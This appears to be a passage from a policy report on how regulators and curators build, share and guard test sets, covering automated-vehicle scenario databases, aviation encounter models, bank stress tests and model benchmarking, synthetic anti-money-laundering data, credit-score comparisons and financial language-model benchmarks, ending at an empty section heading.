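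Nobody had a good plan for funding and maintaining a scenario database. The UN's plan for secret tests of health AI had also lacked steady funding. A scenario database needs new entries whenever traffic changes, for example when a city fills with electric scooters, and staff to check them. Regulators would also have had to agree on what to do with a car that failed the tests.

### France's lists

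France has compiled lists of general scenarios instead of a database of test runs. In September 2024 DGITM invited officials from the transport and interior ministries and two technical organisations to think of situations that an automated vehicle should handle. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024) sorts the results into seven families, including driving-exam manoeuvres, common accidents and acts of courtesy. In one scenario a child runs out from behind other vehicles after a ball, and in another somebody in a parked car opens a door into the road.

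The lists have no legal force, and DGITM argues against treating them as a pass mark. If a regulator accepted passing a finite list of scenarios as proof of safety, the regulator would become responsible for choosing the right ones, and the vendor would have less reason to look for others. DGITM would use the lists to find gaps in a vendor's safety analysis. For example, if a car will drive past parked cars and its vendor has never considered that a door might open, the regulator can reasonably doubt the rest of the vendor's analysis.

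Under this approach, the vendor identifies the most severe version of each scenario, and the regulator's tests use values drawn at random. DGITM assumes that a car that can handle the extreme cases can also handle milder ones. This assumption is plausible for braking distances but less safe for software that learned from examples. A car running such software might react to a sudden cut-in but fail to react to a van drifting slowly across the line, so the random tests should include mild cases too.

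### Safety Pool

The best-known academic database is Safety Pool, which Warwick's WMG department and the company Deepen AI opened to outside users in September 2022. James reported that by early 2023 it had more than 250,000 scenarios and more than 500 organisations had enrolled. Enrolment is a weak measure of use, because an organisation can sign up without testing a car on the scenarios. The British government funds the database, and DGITM lists Warwick University as its owner. Op den Camp and de Gelder still named it among the main databases in 2025.

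Anyone who enrols in Safety Pool can see the public section of its database. To see the restricted section, an organisation has to contribute scenarios of its own. Safety Pool scores each contribution for validity and for how much it differs from what the database already has, then awards credits. The contributor can exchange these credits for other scenarios, but nobody can buy them with money.

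This is a clever way to get companies to share, and it stops a rich vendor from just buying access. But a vendor chooses which situations to contribute and knows them in advance. It has little reason to submit those its own car handles badly, and some reason to submit those that are hard for its rivals' cars. A small university group with no test fleet may also struggle to earn credits, although it can write scenarios from expert knowledge.

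The number of scenarios is also a poor measure of coverage. A thousand versions of the same cut-in would add less than one good description of a motorcyclist falling. Khastgir himself said that a lot of content should not be the target, and that the biggest challenge was showing that a set of scenarios is complete and representative. He also rejected the idea of a "golden set" for every car. The right tests depend on the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and conditions a system is designed for. A campus shuttle, for example, does not need to be tested on motorway merges. The vendor defines this domain, so it has a large say in which tests apply.

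### StreetWise and its recordings

Accident databases, which Safety Pool draws on, can't show how often a situation ends harmlessly. StreetWise can, because it extracts scenarios from ordinary driving. This makes it better suited to estimating risk, but its scenarios depend heavily on what the recording car's software detected. StreetWise takes in lists of detected objects instead of raw camera images, partly because sensor makers don't disclose their conversion methods and partly because the lists take up about a hundredth of the space. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing, the pedestrian will be missing from the scenario, so the scenario can't reveal the same weakness in a car being tested.

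De Gelder and colleagues note that a forward-facing sensor can also miss vehicles crossing from the side, and that roadside cameras and drones can supply the missing data at junctions. A curator should also use these cameras and drones to check a sample of the recordings. Recording rare events still takes an enormous amount of driving. If an event happens on average once in 10,000 hours, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 hours of recordings won't contain it.

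Pooling helps with this, and the European Union has funded two projects to link existing databases. The first, SUNRISE, built a way to search several of them from one place. The second, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the selected scenarios cover a car's operating conditions, and a record of each search so that others can repeat it. Each curator keeps its own data, so nobody has to decide who should own a central database. However, a search still can't find anything that none of the curators collected.

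### Vendors' recordings

Vendors keep nearly all of their fleets' recordings private. The recordings they publish are mainly for research on detecting objects and predicting movement. The nuScenes collection, from the company now called Motional, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or less than six hours of driving. Waymo's public motion data has more than 100,000 clips of the same length, or about 570 hours. Because Waymo selected clips with interesting interactions, the collection is more useful than the same amount of ordinary driving, but it can't be used to estimate how often those interactions occur.

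Published datasets also depend on the plans of the company that publishes them. Argo AI released Argoverse 2 in 2021 and closed the following year. The recordings are still available, but the fleet that made them is gone. Training and test drives in these datasets also often use the same streets, which is a further problem.

A regulator could instead ask vendors for records of the dangerous situations their cars meet after approval. The EU already requires vendors to report safety-relevant incidents, and these could become shared test scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026), a US non-profit that tests products, wants reports to include the distance driven in automated mode, because a count of crashes means little without it. A curator could use the same figure to work out how common each scenario is.

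### Who supplies the scenarios under the law

The rules now divide the work between regulators and vendors, and vendors do most of it.

| Rules | Who chooses the scenarios | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The Commission sets a minimum, the vendor generates the rest, and the authority can add more | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Mainly the vendor, with further tests by the assessor | Awaiting the end of an objection period in January 2027 |
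| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Mainly the vendor, with checks that depend on national law | Adopted in June 2026, for countries to put into national law |
| China's planned national standard | The government standardises some test scenarios | In the approval process in June 2026 |

The EU regulation lists situations such as cut-ins, crossing pedestrians and motorway entries. The vendor generates scenarios for everything else that is reasonably foreseeable and documents its method. It can't limit speed, position and other values to those already in a database. The approval authority chooses the combinations of these values for its tests, may ask for more scenarios, and has to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, so the vendor can't rely on simulation alone.

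The March 2026 amendment has more detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removes the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for this use and requires testers to place an object in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The authority sets the pass criteria, but the vendor specifies the size of the object, which represents the smallest road user its system can detect. An authority should check that the object is no larger than a small child, because a car that passes every test with a larger object might still not stop for a small child.

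The UN forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two texts because countries approve cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale, while countries with other systems can also use Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (UNECE, 2026). The United Nations (2026) sent out Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months.

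This approach largely leaves out the 2019 plan for a common set of scenarios. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the vendor's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough. The vendor runs the simulations, track tests and road tests that support it (UNECE's *ADS*, 2026).

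The assessor can then run confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on interpreting the rules, would have assessors choose these tests based on the car's features, its operating conditions and the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor who starts from the vendor's safety case may easily miss what the vendor overlooked. SAE, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, proposed in *ADS* (2026) that the authority could name missing situations and request more evidence. The French lists would help with this. UNECE's members were still working on guidance in November.

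China's national standard will include standardised test scenarios, according to 王 (2026) in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. This should make cars easier to compare, but vendors may concentrate on the standard scenarios.

The United States helped write the global text but has not committed to using it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, explained in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country decides how much to put into its own law. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a safety case there might get no outside review before sale. Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation the safety case could become a "documentation exercise". That criticism is fair, and it also applies, in a weaker form, to countries whose authorities read the safety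 case but have no test scenarios of their own.

### Should scenarios be secret?

A vendor that trains its car to handle every kind of cut-in (another vehicle moving into its lane just ahead) has made the car safer, whereas training on a medical test set may only inflate the score. Keeping the kinds of scenario secret would therefore do harm, and the regulator would be testing whether engineers had guessed which scenarios it was concerned about.

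A vendor that knows the exact test runs can tune its car to pass them without making it safe in similar situations. Suppose a regulator always tests how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in 10, 20 or 30 metres ahead. A vendor could adjust its car until it passed all three and never notice that it brakes late at 14 metres. Something similar has happened with crash tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, introduced a published test that crashes the driver's front corner of a car into a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their designs, which made drivers safer. In 2016 the institute tried the passenger's corner on seven small SUVs with its top rating for the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger as well as the driver.

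Physical tests are hard to keep secret for long because the car's own cameras record them, and the carmaker can download the recordings the same day. Software that reads medical scans, by contrast, can be tested without its vendor seeing the images. A regulator could keep driving tests hidden by running them in its own simulator, but it would need accurate models of the car's sensors and brakes, which usually come from the carmaker. A car might also recognise a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

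It is sensible to publish the kinds of scenario and the ranges of values, then draw the values at random after the vendor has submitted its final software. DGITM mentions a similar use of random draws, and the EU regulation gives authorities the power to do this. A regulator could also hold back some newly recorded situations, use them once and then publish them, but it should not hold back an urgent hazard. If several cars fail to recognise a fallen motorcyclist, every vendor needs to know immediately, even if telling them spoils a good test.

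### Crash ratings in Europe and the United States

Euro NCAP, a non-profit association based in Belgium, has published crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Its members include several governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and an insurers' research centre. Members pay for some tests. Carmakers can pay to have their own models rated, but this doesn't let them choose the test. They have no membership votes, and Euro NCAP selects the individual cars so that nobody can send in a specially strengthened one.

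Euro NCAP has usually tightened its tests every two or three years and now plans to do so every three. The Fiat Punto received five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although Fiat was still selling largely the same design. Buyers learned that the car had fallen behind, but because the tests change, nobody can directly compare stars from different years.

De Gelder and colleagues explain that Euro NCAP has traditionally chosen test scenarios from accident data, taking account of cost and feasibility. It is adding more variation in weather, lighting, clothing and lane markings, which should make it harder to design a car for one particular dummy and track. So far it has mostly assessed driver assistance, not fully automated driving. The EU regulation nevertheless allows Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance for showing that an automated vehicle avoids pedestrians and cyclists, so a voluntary rating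 scheme has already influenced the law.

NHTSA has run its own programme with public money since the late 1970s. It depends less on carmakers' fees, but it has been much slower to update its tests. The last major overhaul applied to 2011 models. NHTSA proposed another in 2015 but did not complete it. In November 2024 it decided to add four driver-assistance technologies, including automatic braking for pedestrians, which Euro NCAP had been testing since 2016. NHTSA later postponed the change to the 2027 model year.

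Part of the delay comes from procedure. NHTSA has to publish its proposals, invite comments and respond to them, while Euro NCAP's members can agree on a new protocol among themselves. The American process gives outsiders a better chance to object. NHTSA also has to wait for political priorities to settle. For driver-assistance features, it has relied largely on test results that carmakers submit, with some checks of its own. Public funding therefore hasn't guaranteed quick updates to the tests or fully independent testing.

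### Aircraft encounters

Aviation has come closest to the regulators' database that Britain proposed for cars. Airliners carry equipment that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Real near-collisions are too rare and dangerous to test this equipment with, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the US government, built statistical models of how aircraft come close to each other in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was among the sponsors.

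The laboratory used months of recordings from more than a hundred radars. Its model for aircraft under air traffic control works roughly as follows.

1. It picks an altitude and type of airspace, according to how often encounters happen there.
2. It picks the two aircraft's speeds, climb rates and turn rates. These depend on one another, since a low-flying aircraft is more likely to be slow.
3. It changes the climb and turn rates from moment to moment, as real pilots do.
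4. A simulator runs the encounter twice, once with the collision-avoidance system and once without.

Testers count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the number with the system divided by the number without it. If a million encounters produce 3,000 near-collisions without the system and 300 with it, the ratio is 0.1. The system may have caused some of the 300 by sending an aircraft the wrong way, so testers count those separately.

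RTCA, a US body where companies and government agencies jointly write aviation standards, used these models for its standards on newer collision-avoidance equipment and on systems that keep drones away from other aircraft. The government paid for the data and the models, Lincoln Laboratory, which had no equipment to sell, maintained them, and industry helped decide what was good enough. The laboratory was not entirely neutral, because it also helped design ACAS X, the newest family of collision-avoidance systems. Testers reduced this problem by also using European encounter models and recordings of real encounters.

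The models are public, but this does little harm because a tester can generate a million new encounters whenever it needs them, so a vendor gains nothing by memorising old ones. A vendor could still tune its system to a model's assumptions, for example about how often pilots turn, so comparisons with fresh radar data are still necessary.

Road regulators would find this hard to copy. Radar covers much of the airspace and the government already has the recordings, whereas no public body tracks every car and cyclist. Aviation also has a simple definition of a near-collision. Under the UN rules, an automated car must be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and Consumer Reports has asked how anyone would measure that. A government could start with a smaller area, such as busy junctions in a few cities, and use roadside cameras to record encounters between people and vehicles. It would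 then own the recordings and wouldn't have to ask carmakers how often each kind of encounter happens, which helps determine whether their cars pass.

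## Test sets in finance

A bank already holds most of what it needs to test a lending or fraud model, because its records show which customers repaid and which payments were fraudulent. Most testing therefore happens inside the bank. Regulators run the best-established shared tests, which concern a bank's capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors do. Shared tests for systems that approve loans or flag suspicious payments are rarer, and one of the most promising relies on artificial customers.

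### How a bank tests a model

Usually one team builds a model and a separate validation unit examines it. Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default and has records of loans made from 2019 to 2023.

1. The developers build the model on 80% of the borrowers from 2019 to 2022.
2. They test it on the other 20%. This out-of-sample test should expose a model that has memorised its training data.
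3. They test it on the loans from 2023. This out-of-time test also shows how the model copes when the economy changes.
4. The validation unit examines the data and assumptions, repeats the important tests and may compare the model with a simpler one.
5. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with the defaults that follow, and adjusts or replaces it if the gap grows too large.

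All of these methods fit the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. US regulators generally expect a bank to validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent need can start sooner if it limits the model's use or watches it more closely. The guidance isn't enforceable, but examiners can act if a bank's handling of models is unsafe or breaks the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

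In-house testing avoids a major weakness of medical vendors' results, because the bank tests the model on the kind of customer the model will be used for. How hard the bank looks for faults probably depends on whom they harm. If a credit model is too optimistic, the bank loses money. If a money-laundering detector misses a criminal, most of the harm falls on other people, and a detector that raises few alerts is cheap to run. The bank can even gain when the model that sets its capital requirement underestimates risk, because it can then operate with less capital.

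A bank looking only at its own data can also miss a fault that many banks share. Suppose 200 banks buy the same fraud detector, and a new scam gets past it three times a year at each of them. A validation unit at one bank may put its three cases down to bad luck, but 600 across all the banks would be an obvious pattern. The US guidance covers models that rely on the same data or assumptions, but only within one bank.

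Pooling lenders' records would be difficult. Lenders have a duty of confidentiality, and they also have commercial reasons not to show rivals whom they lend to and at what price. Whether a loan is recorded as a default also depends partly on the lender. One lender may count a loan as defaulted once it is 90 days overdue, and another only after it gives up on collecting the debt. A lender that phones late payers in the first week may also have fewer defaults than a rival with identical customers.

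### The same portfolio for every bank

European regulators compare banks' models without pooling customers' records. Many large banks in the European Union use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and Article 78 of the EU's capital requirements directive requires supervisors to compare the results every year. The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that coordinates the work, looks for what it calls "undue variability". According to Mondaq's *Regulatory monitoring EU version*, the market risk part of the 2026 exercise covers banks that still use internal models under the existing rules.

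The market risk part is a hypothetical portfolio exercise, as an EBA text reposted by Polit-X describes it. Every bank receives the same list of imaginary investments, such as bonds and share options, and runs its own model on them. In an invented example, nine banks estimate the loss that one portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Their answers, in millions of euros, are:

4, 8, 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5, 11, 11.5, 12

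The middle half of the answers runs from 9 to 11, a width of 2. A common statistical rule flags any answer more than one and a half widths outside that range, which here means below 6 or above 14. The bank that answered 4 is an outlier, and its supervisor will want an explanation. The bank may have misread the terms of an option, or its model may leave out a risk that the other banks' models include.

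The comparison can't show whether the other eight banks are right. If the correct figure were 15, and all nine banks went wrong because they built their models on the same calm years, eight of them would still pass. If the ninth had answered 15 instead of 4, the same rule would have flagged it even though it was correct.

Banks that know their results will be compared with other banks' have a reason to move their models towards the middle. According to the EBA text on the 2024 exercise, the spread of market risk results had fallen again. That could mean that banks had corrected mistakes, or only that their models had become more alike. To tell which, a curator needs a correct answer that doesn't come from the banks' models.

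In its 2025 benchmarking exercise, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) compared banks' results from the standardised approach to market risk, in which regulators prescribe most of the calculation. Banks still have to price the investments themselves, but a large difference between their results is much more likely to be a mistake when they are all supposed to use the same formulas.

For credit risk, banks report on their own loans, and the EBA (2026) compared the banks' estimated probabilities of default with the default rates that followed, including averages over ten years. The comparison works well for credit cards, where defaults are common, but badly for loans to very large companies. Suppose a bank has 200 such loans and estimates the yearly chance of default at 0.1%, when it is really 0.3%. There is a 55% chance that none will default in a given year, so the bank's estimate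 will usually look accurate. Over ten years the bank would expect two defaults and get about six, but a single recession could also cause a gap of that size.

A regulator could use the same approach for AI lending systems by sending every lender 1,000 fictional loan applications. The results would show which lenders disagreed with the rest, but not who was right, because fictional people never repay or default. Some applications could have a known answer, because a lender should treat two applicants the same way if they differ only in a name that suggests their ethnic origin.

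### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Federal Reserve's stress test also puts every bank through the same exercise, but the regulator runs its own models on each bank's real loans and investments. It imagines a severe recession and projects what would happen to each bank over nine quarters. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 component models used for this. Some project losses on particular kinds of loan, and others project income or trading losses. The regulator assumes that the bank doesn't shrink during the recession, so a bank can't pass by planning to stop lending.

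The result affects how much capital the bank must have. Suppose its capital starts at 12% of its risk-weighted assets and falls to 9% at the worst point of the imagined recession. If the bank plans to pay a year's dividends worth 0.5% of those assets, its stress capital buffer is 12 − 9 + 0.5 = 3.5%, which it must hold on top of the ordinary minimum.

Until recently the Federal Reserve kept the details of its models secret, and in 2019 it gave two main reasons. First, banks could use the details to improve their results without reducing their risks. They might also all buy the assets that did well in the models, leaving the largest banks exposed to the same shock. Second, banks might copy the regulator's models instead of developing their own ability to judge risk, a problem known as model monoculture. The Federal Reserve therefore published the structure and main variables of its models,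 but not enough for a bank to reproduce its result.

A bank could use the missing details to take more risk without doing worse on the test. Suppose the model applies a 3% loss rate to every loan to a company with a certain credit rating. A bank that knows this can lend to the riskiest companies with that rating and charge them more interest. If those loans would actually lose 6% in a recession, a $50 billion portfolio would have $1.5 billion in losses that the test doesn't count.

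Large banks disliked the secrecy because they couldn't predict their own capital requirements. Industry groups sued in December 2024, complaining of opaque models and volatile results. Hintze (2026) reports that the lawsuit prompted the Federal Reserve's proposals of October 2025. It published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models with the proposals and asked for comments.

*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a memo by Federal Reserve staff, sets out the case for publication. Outsiders could find mistakes and suggest better models. Banks could plan ahead, investors could judge banks' risks more easily, and people would have more reason to trust that the test was fair. The staff also accepted that publication could encourage a monoculture and delay changes to the models while risks built up in areas the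 test treated mildly.

| | Before the reform | Proposed in 2025 and largely adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Structure and main variables public | Equations and coefficients published every year |
| Important changes to models | Decided inside the Federal Reserve | Public comment first |
| Recession scenario | Released by 15 February | Draft in mid-October, final version by 15 February |
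| Date of the bank's accounts | 31 December | 30 September |
| Capital buffer | Based on the latest result | Average of the latest two results, from 2028 |

A change to a model counts as important if it could move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by at least 0.1. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, 0.2 points is $2 billion of capital. Under this threshold, the regulator can make small repairs quickly, but repairing a serious gap in the models would have to wait.

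Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). His most persuasive point is that banks will object wherever a model overstates their losses and keep quiet wherever it understates them, so the models will become steadily more lenient even if every objection is correct. Barr also pointed out that the regulator could not take the details back if publication turned out badly, and that it had acknowledged the extra gaming without estimating how much capital it would cost.

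Barr calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by roughly one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or about $115 billion. The staff expected changes to the income model to offset most of this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the income model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates of income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. A medical curator would face the same problem if vendors supplied some of the correct answers.

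The reform slowed the stress test before taking effect. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep the existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones using models revised in light of the comments. The 2026 test still went ahead, generally with the 2025 models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called this the stagnation he had predicted. One year's delay during a change of rules is weak evidence of permanent stagnation, but it left banks with buffers that did not reflect their latest risks.

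The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules closely follow the proposals, according to 鲍 (*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Under one change, banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, which may make the tests a little harder to game.

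The Federal Reserve expects capital requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, and averaging two years' results could achieve this by itself. Two consecutive averages share one result, so they differ by half the gap between the newest result and the oldest. If results vary independently from year to year, the typical change is exactly half as large as it would be without averaging. The drawback is that the buffer is slower to reflect a worse result. A bank whose result worsens from 3% to 5% will have a buffer of 4% in the first year. A curator who averaged a medical product's last two scores would also reduce the effect of luck, but would be slower to notice a faulty update.

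Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the regulator should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to look for weaknesses. As a compromise, the regulator could base capital requirements on the published test and also run a second test with unpublished scenarios. Banks would then have predictable requirements, and the regulator could still find out which of them had prepared only for the published recession.

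### Artificial money launderers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has helped build a dataset for systems that detect money laundering. Its partners, according to Gosland, Mueller and colleagues in *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*, were the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI; Plenitude, a consultancy that specialises in financial crime; and Napier AI, which sells anti-money-laundering software. The partners used real data from British retail banks to create an entirely synthetic dataset, and added laundering scenarios based on methods seen in financial markets.

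Projects of this kind often work in two stages. First, a generator learns patterns in real accounts, such as when salaries arrive and how much people spend on rent, and produces invented customers who behave similarly. The curator then adds invented criminals. For example, twelve account holders might each receive a few hundred pounds and forward it to the same person within an hour.

Adding the criminals to the test data solves a problem that real data can't, because a bank never identifies all the launderers among its customers. Suppose it has 100 and has identified 40 of them. A new detector flags 60 accounts, of which 30 belong to known launderers, 25 to undiscovered launderers and five to innocent people.

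| | Measured against the bank's records | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 92% |
| Share of launderers found | 75% | 55% |

The bank's records make the detector look worse at avoiding false alarms and better at finding criminals than it is. With synthetic data, the curator knows whether each account belongs to a criminal and can measure both abilities correctly.

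Synthetic test data must resemble real banking data closely enough for the test results to be meaningful. To check this, a curator can compare the size and timing of payments in the two datasets, or train one detector on each and see whether they perform equally well on real accounts. To check privacy, the curator can look for synthetic customers who are suspiciously similar to real ones, and test whether an attacker could work out that a particular person's records were used to build the generator.

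These aims conflict, especially for unusual customers. A person who sells one expensive painting every spring may be recognisable even without a name, so a generator designed to protect privacy will blur that pattern or leave it out. But unusual honest customers cause many of a detector's false alarms, so a dataset without them would make detectors look better than they are.

The proportion of criminals in a test set also affects how many of a detector's alerts are correct. Suppose a detector finds 80% of launderers and wrongly flags 2% of honest customers. If launderers make up 5% of the accounts in a test, 68% of its alerts will be correct. If they make up 0.1% of a real bank's customers, only about 4% will be correct. A curator may have good reasons to include extra criminals, since a score based on only a handful would be very noisy. But the curator should also report what the result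 implies for a realistic population.

Napier AI's involvement helps because a vendor of detection software knows which methods criminals use and which data a detector needs. But it would give the company a head start if the FCA ever used this dataset to rank products. The FCA could avoid that by having somebody else write the scenarios for the ranking. In any case, the scenarios come from methods that investigators already know, so a good score is little evidence of how a detector would handle a new method.

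The FCA has not used the data as a sequestered test. It planned to provide them through its Digital Sandbox, an online service where firms can try out new products, for a sprint that closed to applications on 26 April 2026. Participants were to work with the data throughout the sprint and then meet to share what they had learned. This suits firms still developing a detector, but they could easily tune their systems to the dataset. For a proper test, the FCA could run the generator again, add different launderers and keep the new data to itself. That would cost far less than asking banks for more records, at least until customers' habits changed enough to make the generator outdated.

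### Testing a firm's own system

In its AI Live Testing programme, the FCA examines systems that firms are ready to use with real customers. The first participants were Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Many of the systems deal with the public, for example by helping people in debt or giving financial advice. The FCA works with Advai, a British company that tests AI, to help each firm develop and assess its system. The FCA planned to start testing with a second group of firms in April 2026.

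There is no common test set, because a chatbot that handles complaints and a system that recommends savings accounts need different cases. The programme can examine how a system works with the firm's older software and how it responds to unexpected questions from customers. A fixed set of cases would miss much of this. But nobody can use the results to compare two products. The programme can also reach only a small part of the market, with five to ten firms planned for each group.

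The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents were unsure how good a system has to be, and asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is needed, and whether a system that matches a human is ready for use. A test set alone can't settle this. If a debt-advice system handles 100,000 conversations with 95% accuracy, it makes 5,000 errors, and the harm depends heavily on whether it gave people the wrong office hours or told them to stop paying their rent.

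Some respondents struggled to get enough good data to test their systems. Others said that vendors couldn't or wouldn't reveal their models' known biases and margins of error, so firms tended to use only models they had built themselves. Those firms may be rejecting good products for lack of evidence. A small vendor with a sound product could gain a lot from an independent test that buyers trusted.

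Respondents also wanted the programme to stay separate from the FCA's supervision of firms. That would make participants more willing to reveal faults, but it would be awkward for the regulator if it found a serious one. The FCA is also helping to build systems that it may later have to judge. Advai has a possible conflict of interest too, since the banks that take part are likely customers for its testing services. The FCA has promised to publish an evaluation after about 12 months, which should cover the systems that performed badly.

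### Credit scores and the owners of the records

In the United States, two companies that sell credit scores disagree about whose score is better. FICO has dominated the market for decades. Its main competitor, VantageScore, belongs to Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three large credit bureaus. The bureaus also own the records used to calculate both scores, and they sell both. FICO therefore depends on its competitor's owners for the data to build and test its scores.

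To compare the two models fairly, a tester takes people's credit records as they stood on a certain day, runs both models on them, and checks two years later who has fallen behind on a loan. But the tester has to make several choices that can favour one model. Each company has published comparisons in which its own score does better.

One of these choices is which people to include. FICO's usual scores require at least six months of credit history, while VantageScore can score people with much less. If the tester includes only people who have both scores, the comparison ignores VantageScore's wider coverage. If the tester includes everybody, only VantageScore is tested on people with little credit history. A curator should report accuracy for the people both models can score, and both coverage and accuracy for the rest. The American study of eye-screening software raised a similar problem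 with unreadable photographs.

The mortgage market has a more independent source of repayment data. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy a large share of American mortgages and know which borrowers failed to repay. A 2018 law led their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to set up a process for testing new credit scores. The agency first proposed excluding any score whose developer shared an owner with a credit bureau, which would have ruled out VantageScore, but it dropped that ban from the final rule in 2019. In 2022 it approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0.

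Dropping the ban was reasonable. A conflict of interest is a good reason to keep VantageScore's owners from running the test, but it doesn't show that their product is bad. Excluding VantageScore would also have protected FICO from its main competitor.

Even Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's records aren't neutral, because lenders used older FICO scores to decide who got a mortgage. Suppose an old score and a new one each divide applicants into good and bad risks, and all four combinations are equally common.

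| Old score | New score | Share who would default | Did the lender approve them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 2% | Yes |
| Good | Bad | 10% | Yes |
| Bad | Good | 10% | No |
| Bad | Bad | 30% | No |

The old and new scores are equally useful among all applicants. With either score, 6% of the people rated good and 20% of those rated bad would default. The lender's records cover only people whom the old score rated good. Among these borrowers, the new score separates those with a 2% risk of default from those with a 10% risk, but the old score can't separate them because it rated them all good. The new score looks better only because the lender used the old one to choose the borrowers.

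Real lenders also consider income, savings and the size of the loan, so the effect is weaker than this. It can still bias a comparison between a new score and the one that lenders have been using. Comparing two new scores is safer, though a new score that closely resembles the old one will be at a disadvantage. A bank that tests a replacement for its own lending model has the same problem. The bank could reduce the problem by approving a small random sample of applicants whom the old model would reject, if it's willing to accept the losses.

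Publishing the data lets outsiders check these choices. In 2024 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began releasing past VantageScore 4.0 scores for loans they had bought, with FICO 10T scores to follow later. Until then, lenders and researchers could test only one of the two new scores on those loans. A curator comparing rival products should release the results for all of them on the same day.

### Benchmarks for financial language models

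Banks increasingly use language models to read reports, answer customers and help staff with research. The people who build tests for this work often have products to sell. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, tested its BloombergGPT model in 2023 on public test sets and its own private ones. The model beat several open models by a much wider margin on Bloomberg's private tests of market sentiment than on the public ones. The private results may fairly reflect how useful the model was to Bloomberg, whose staff needed it for those tasks. An outside buyer would have learned more from the public results, because they couldn't check the cases or labels in the private tests.

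Patronus AI, a company that sells tools for testing AI, led the development of FinanceBench in the same year. It contains more than 10,000 questions about companies' public filings, such as how much a firm spent on equipment in a given year. The developers made 150 of the questions freely available. With so few questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a three-point difference between two products is weak evidence that one is better. These questions have also been public for three years, so models may have been trained on them.

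Vals AI, another testing company, publishes a small sample of its Finance Agent test and keeps most of the questions private. This protects better against contamination, but buyers have to trust Vals AI's answer key and marking. AI companies have quoted the results when launching new models. Buyers should also ask whether those companies pay Vals AI for anything, for the reasons discussed under bond ratings.

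Universities have produced most of the open alternatives, sometimes with banks' help. FinQA, which researchers from several American universities and J.P. Morgan released in 2021, has about 8,000 questions that require calculations from company reports. Because the questions are public, a high score in 2026 may partly reflect memorization, just as memorized share prices can improve a model's forecasts of past periods.

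Test questions based on company filings are easy to renew, because thousands of American companies publish new accounts every quarter and no model can have trained on a report that came out this morning. A curator could pay analysts to write 300 questions in the week after the reports appear, test every model within days and then publish the questions. The curator would have to give the models the documents and block their internet access.

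Even a fresh test on public filings would be a poor guide to how well a model does some of the work banks want done. A model that reads annual reports well may still misunderstand an angry customer's letter about a missing payment. The bank holds those letters and can't publish them, so it has to build a test from them itself. It could have two experienced complaint handlers label each letter independently, and keep the letters on which they disagree.

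## Four cases in which a test was captured or gamed

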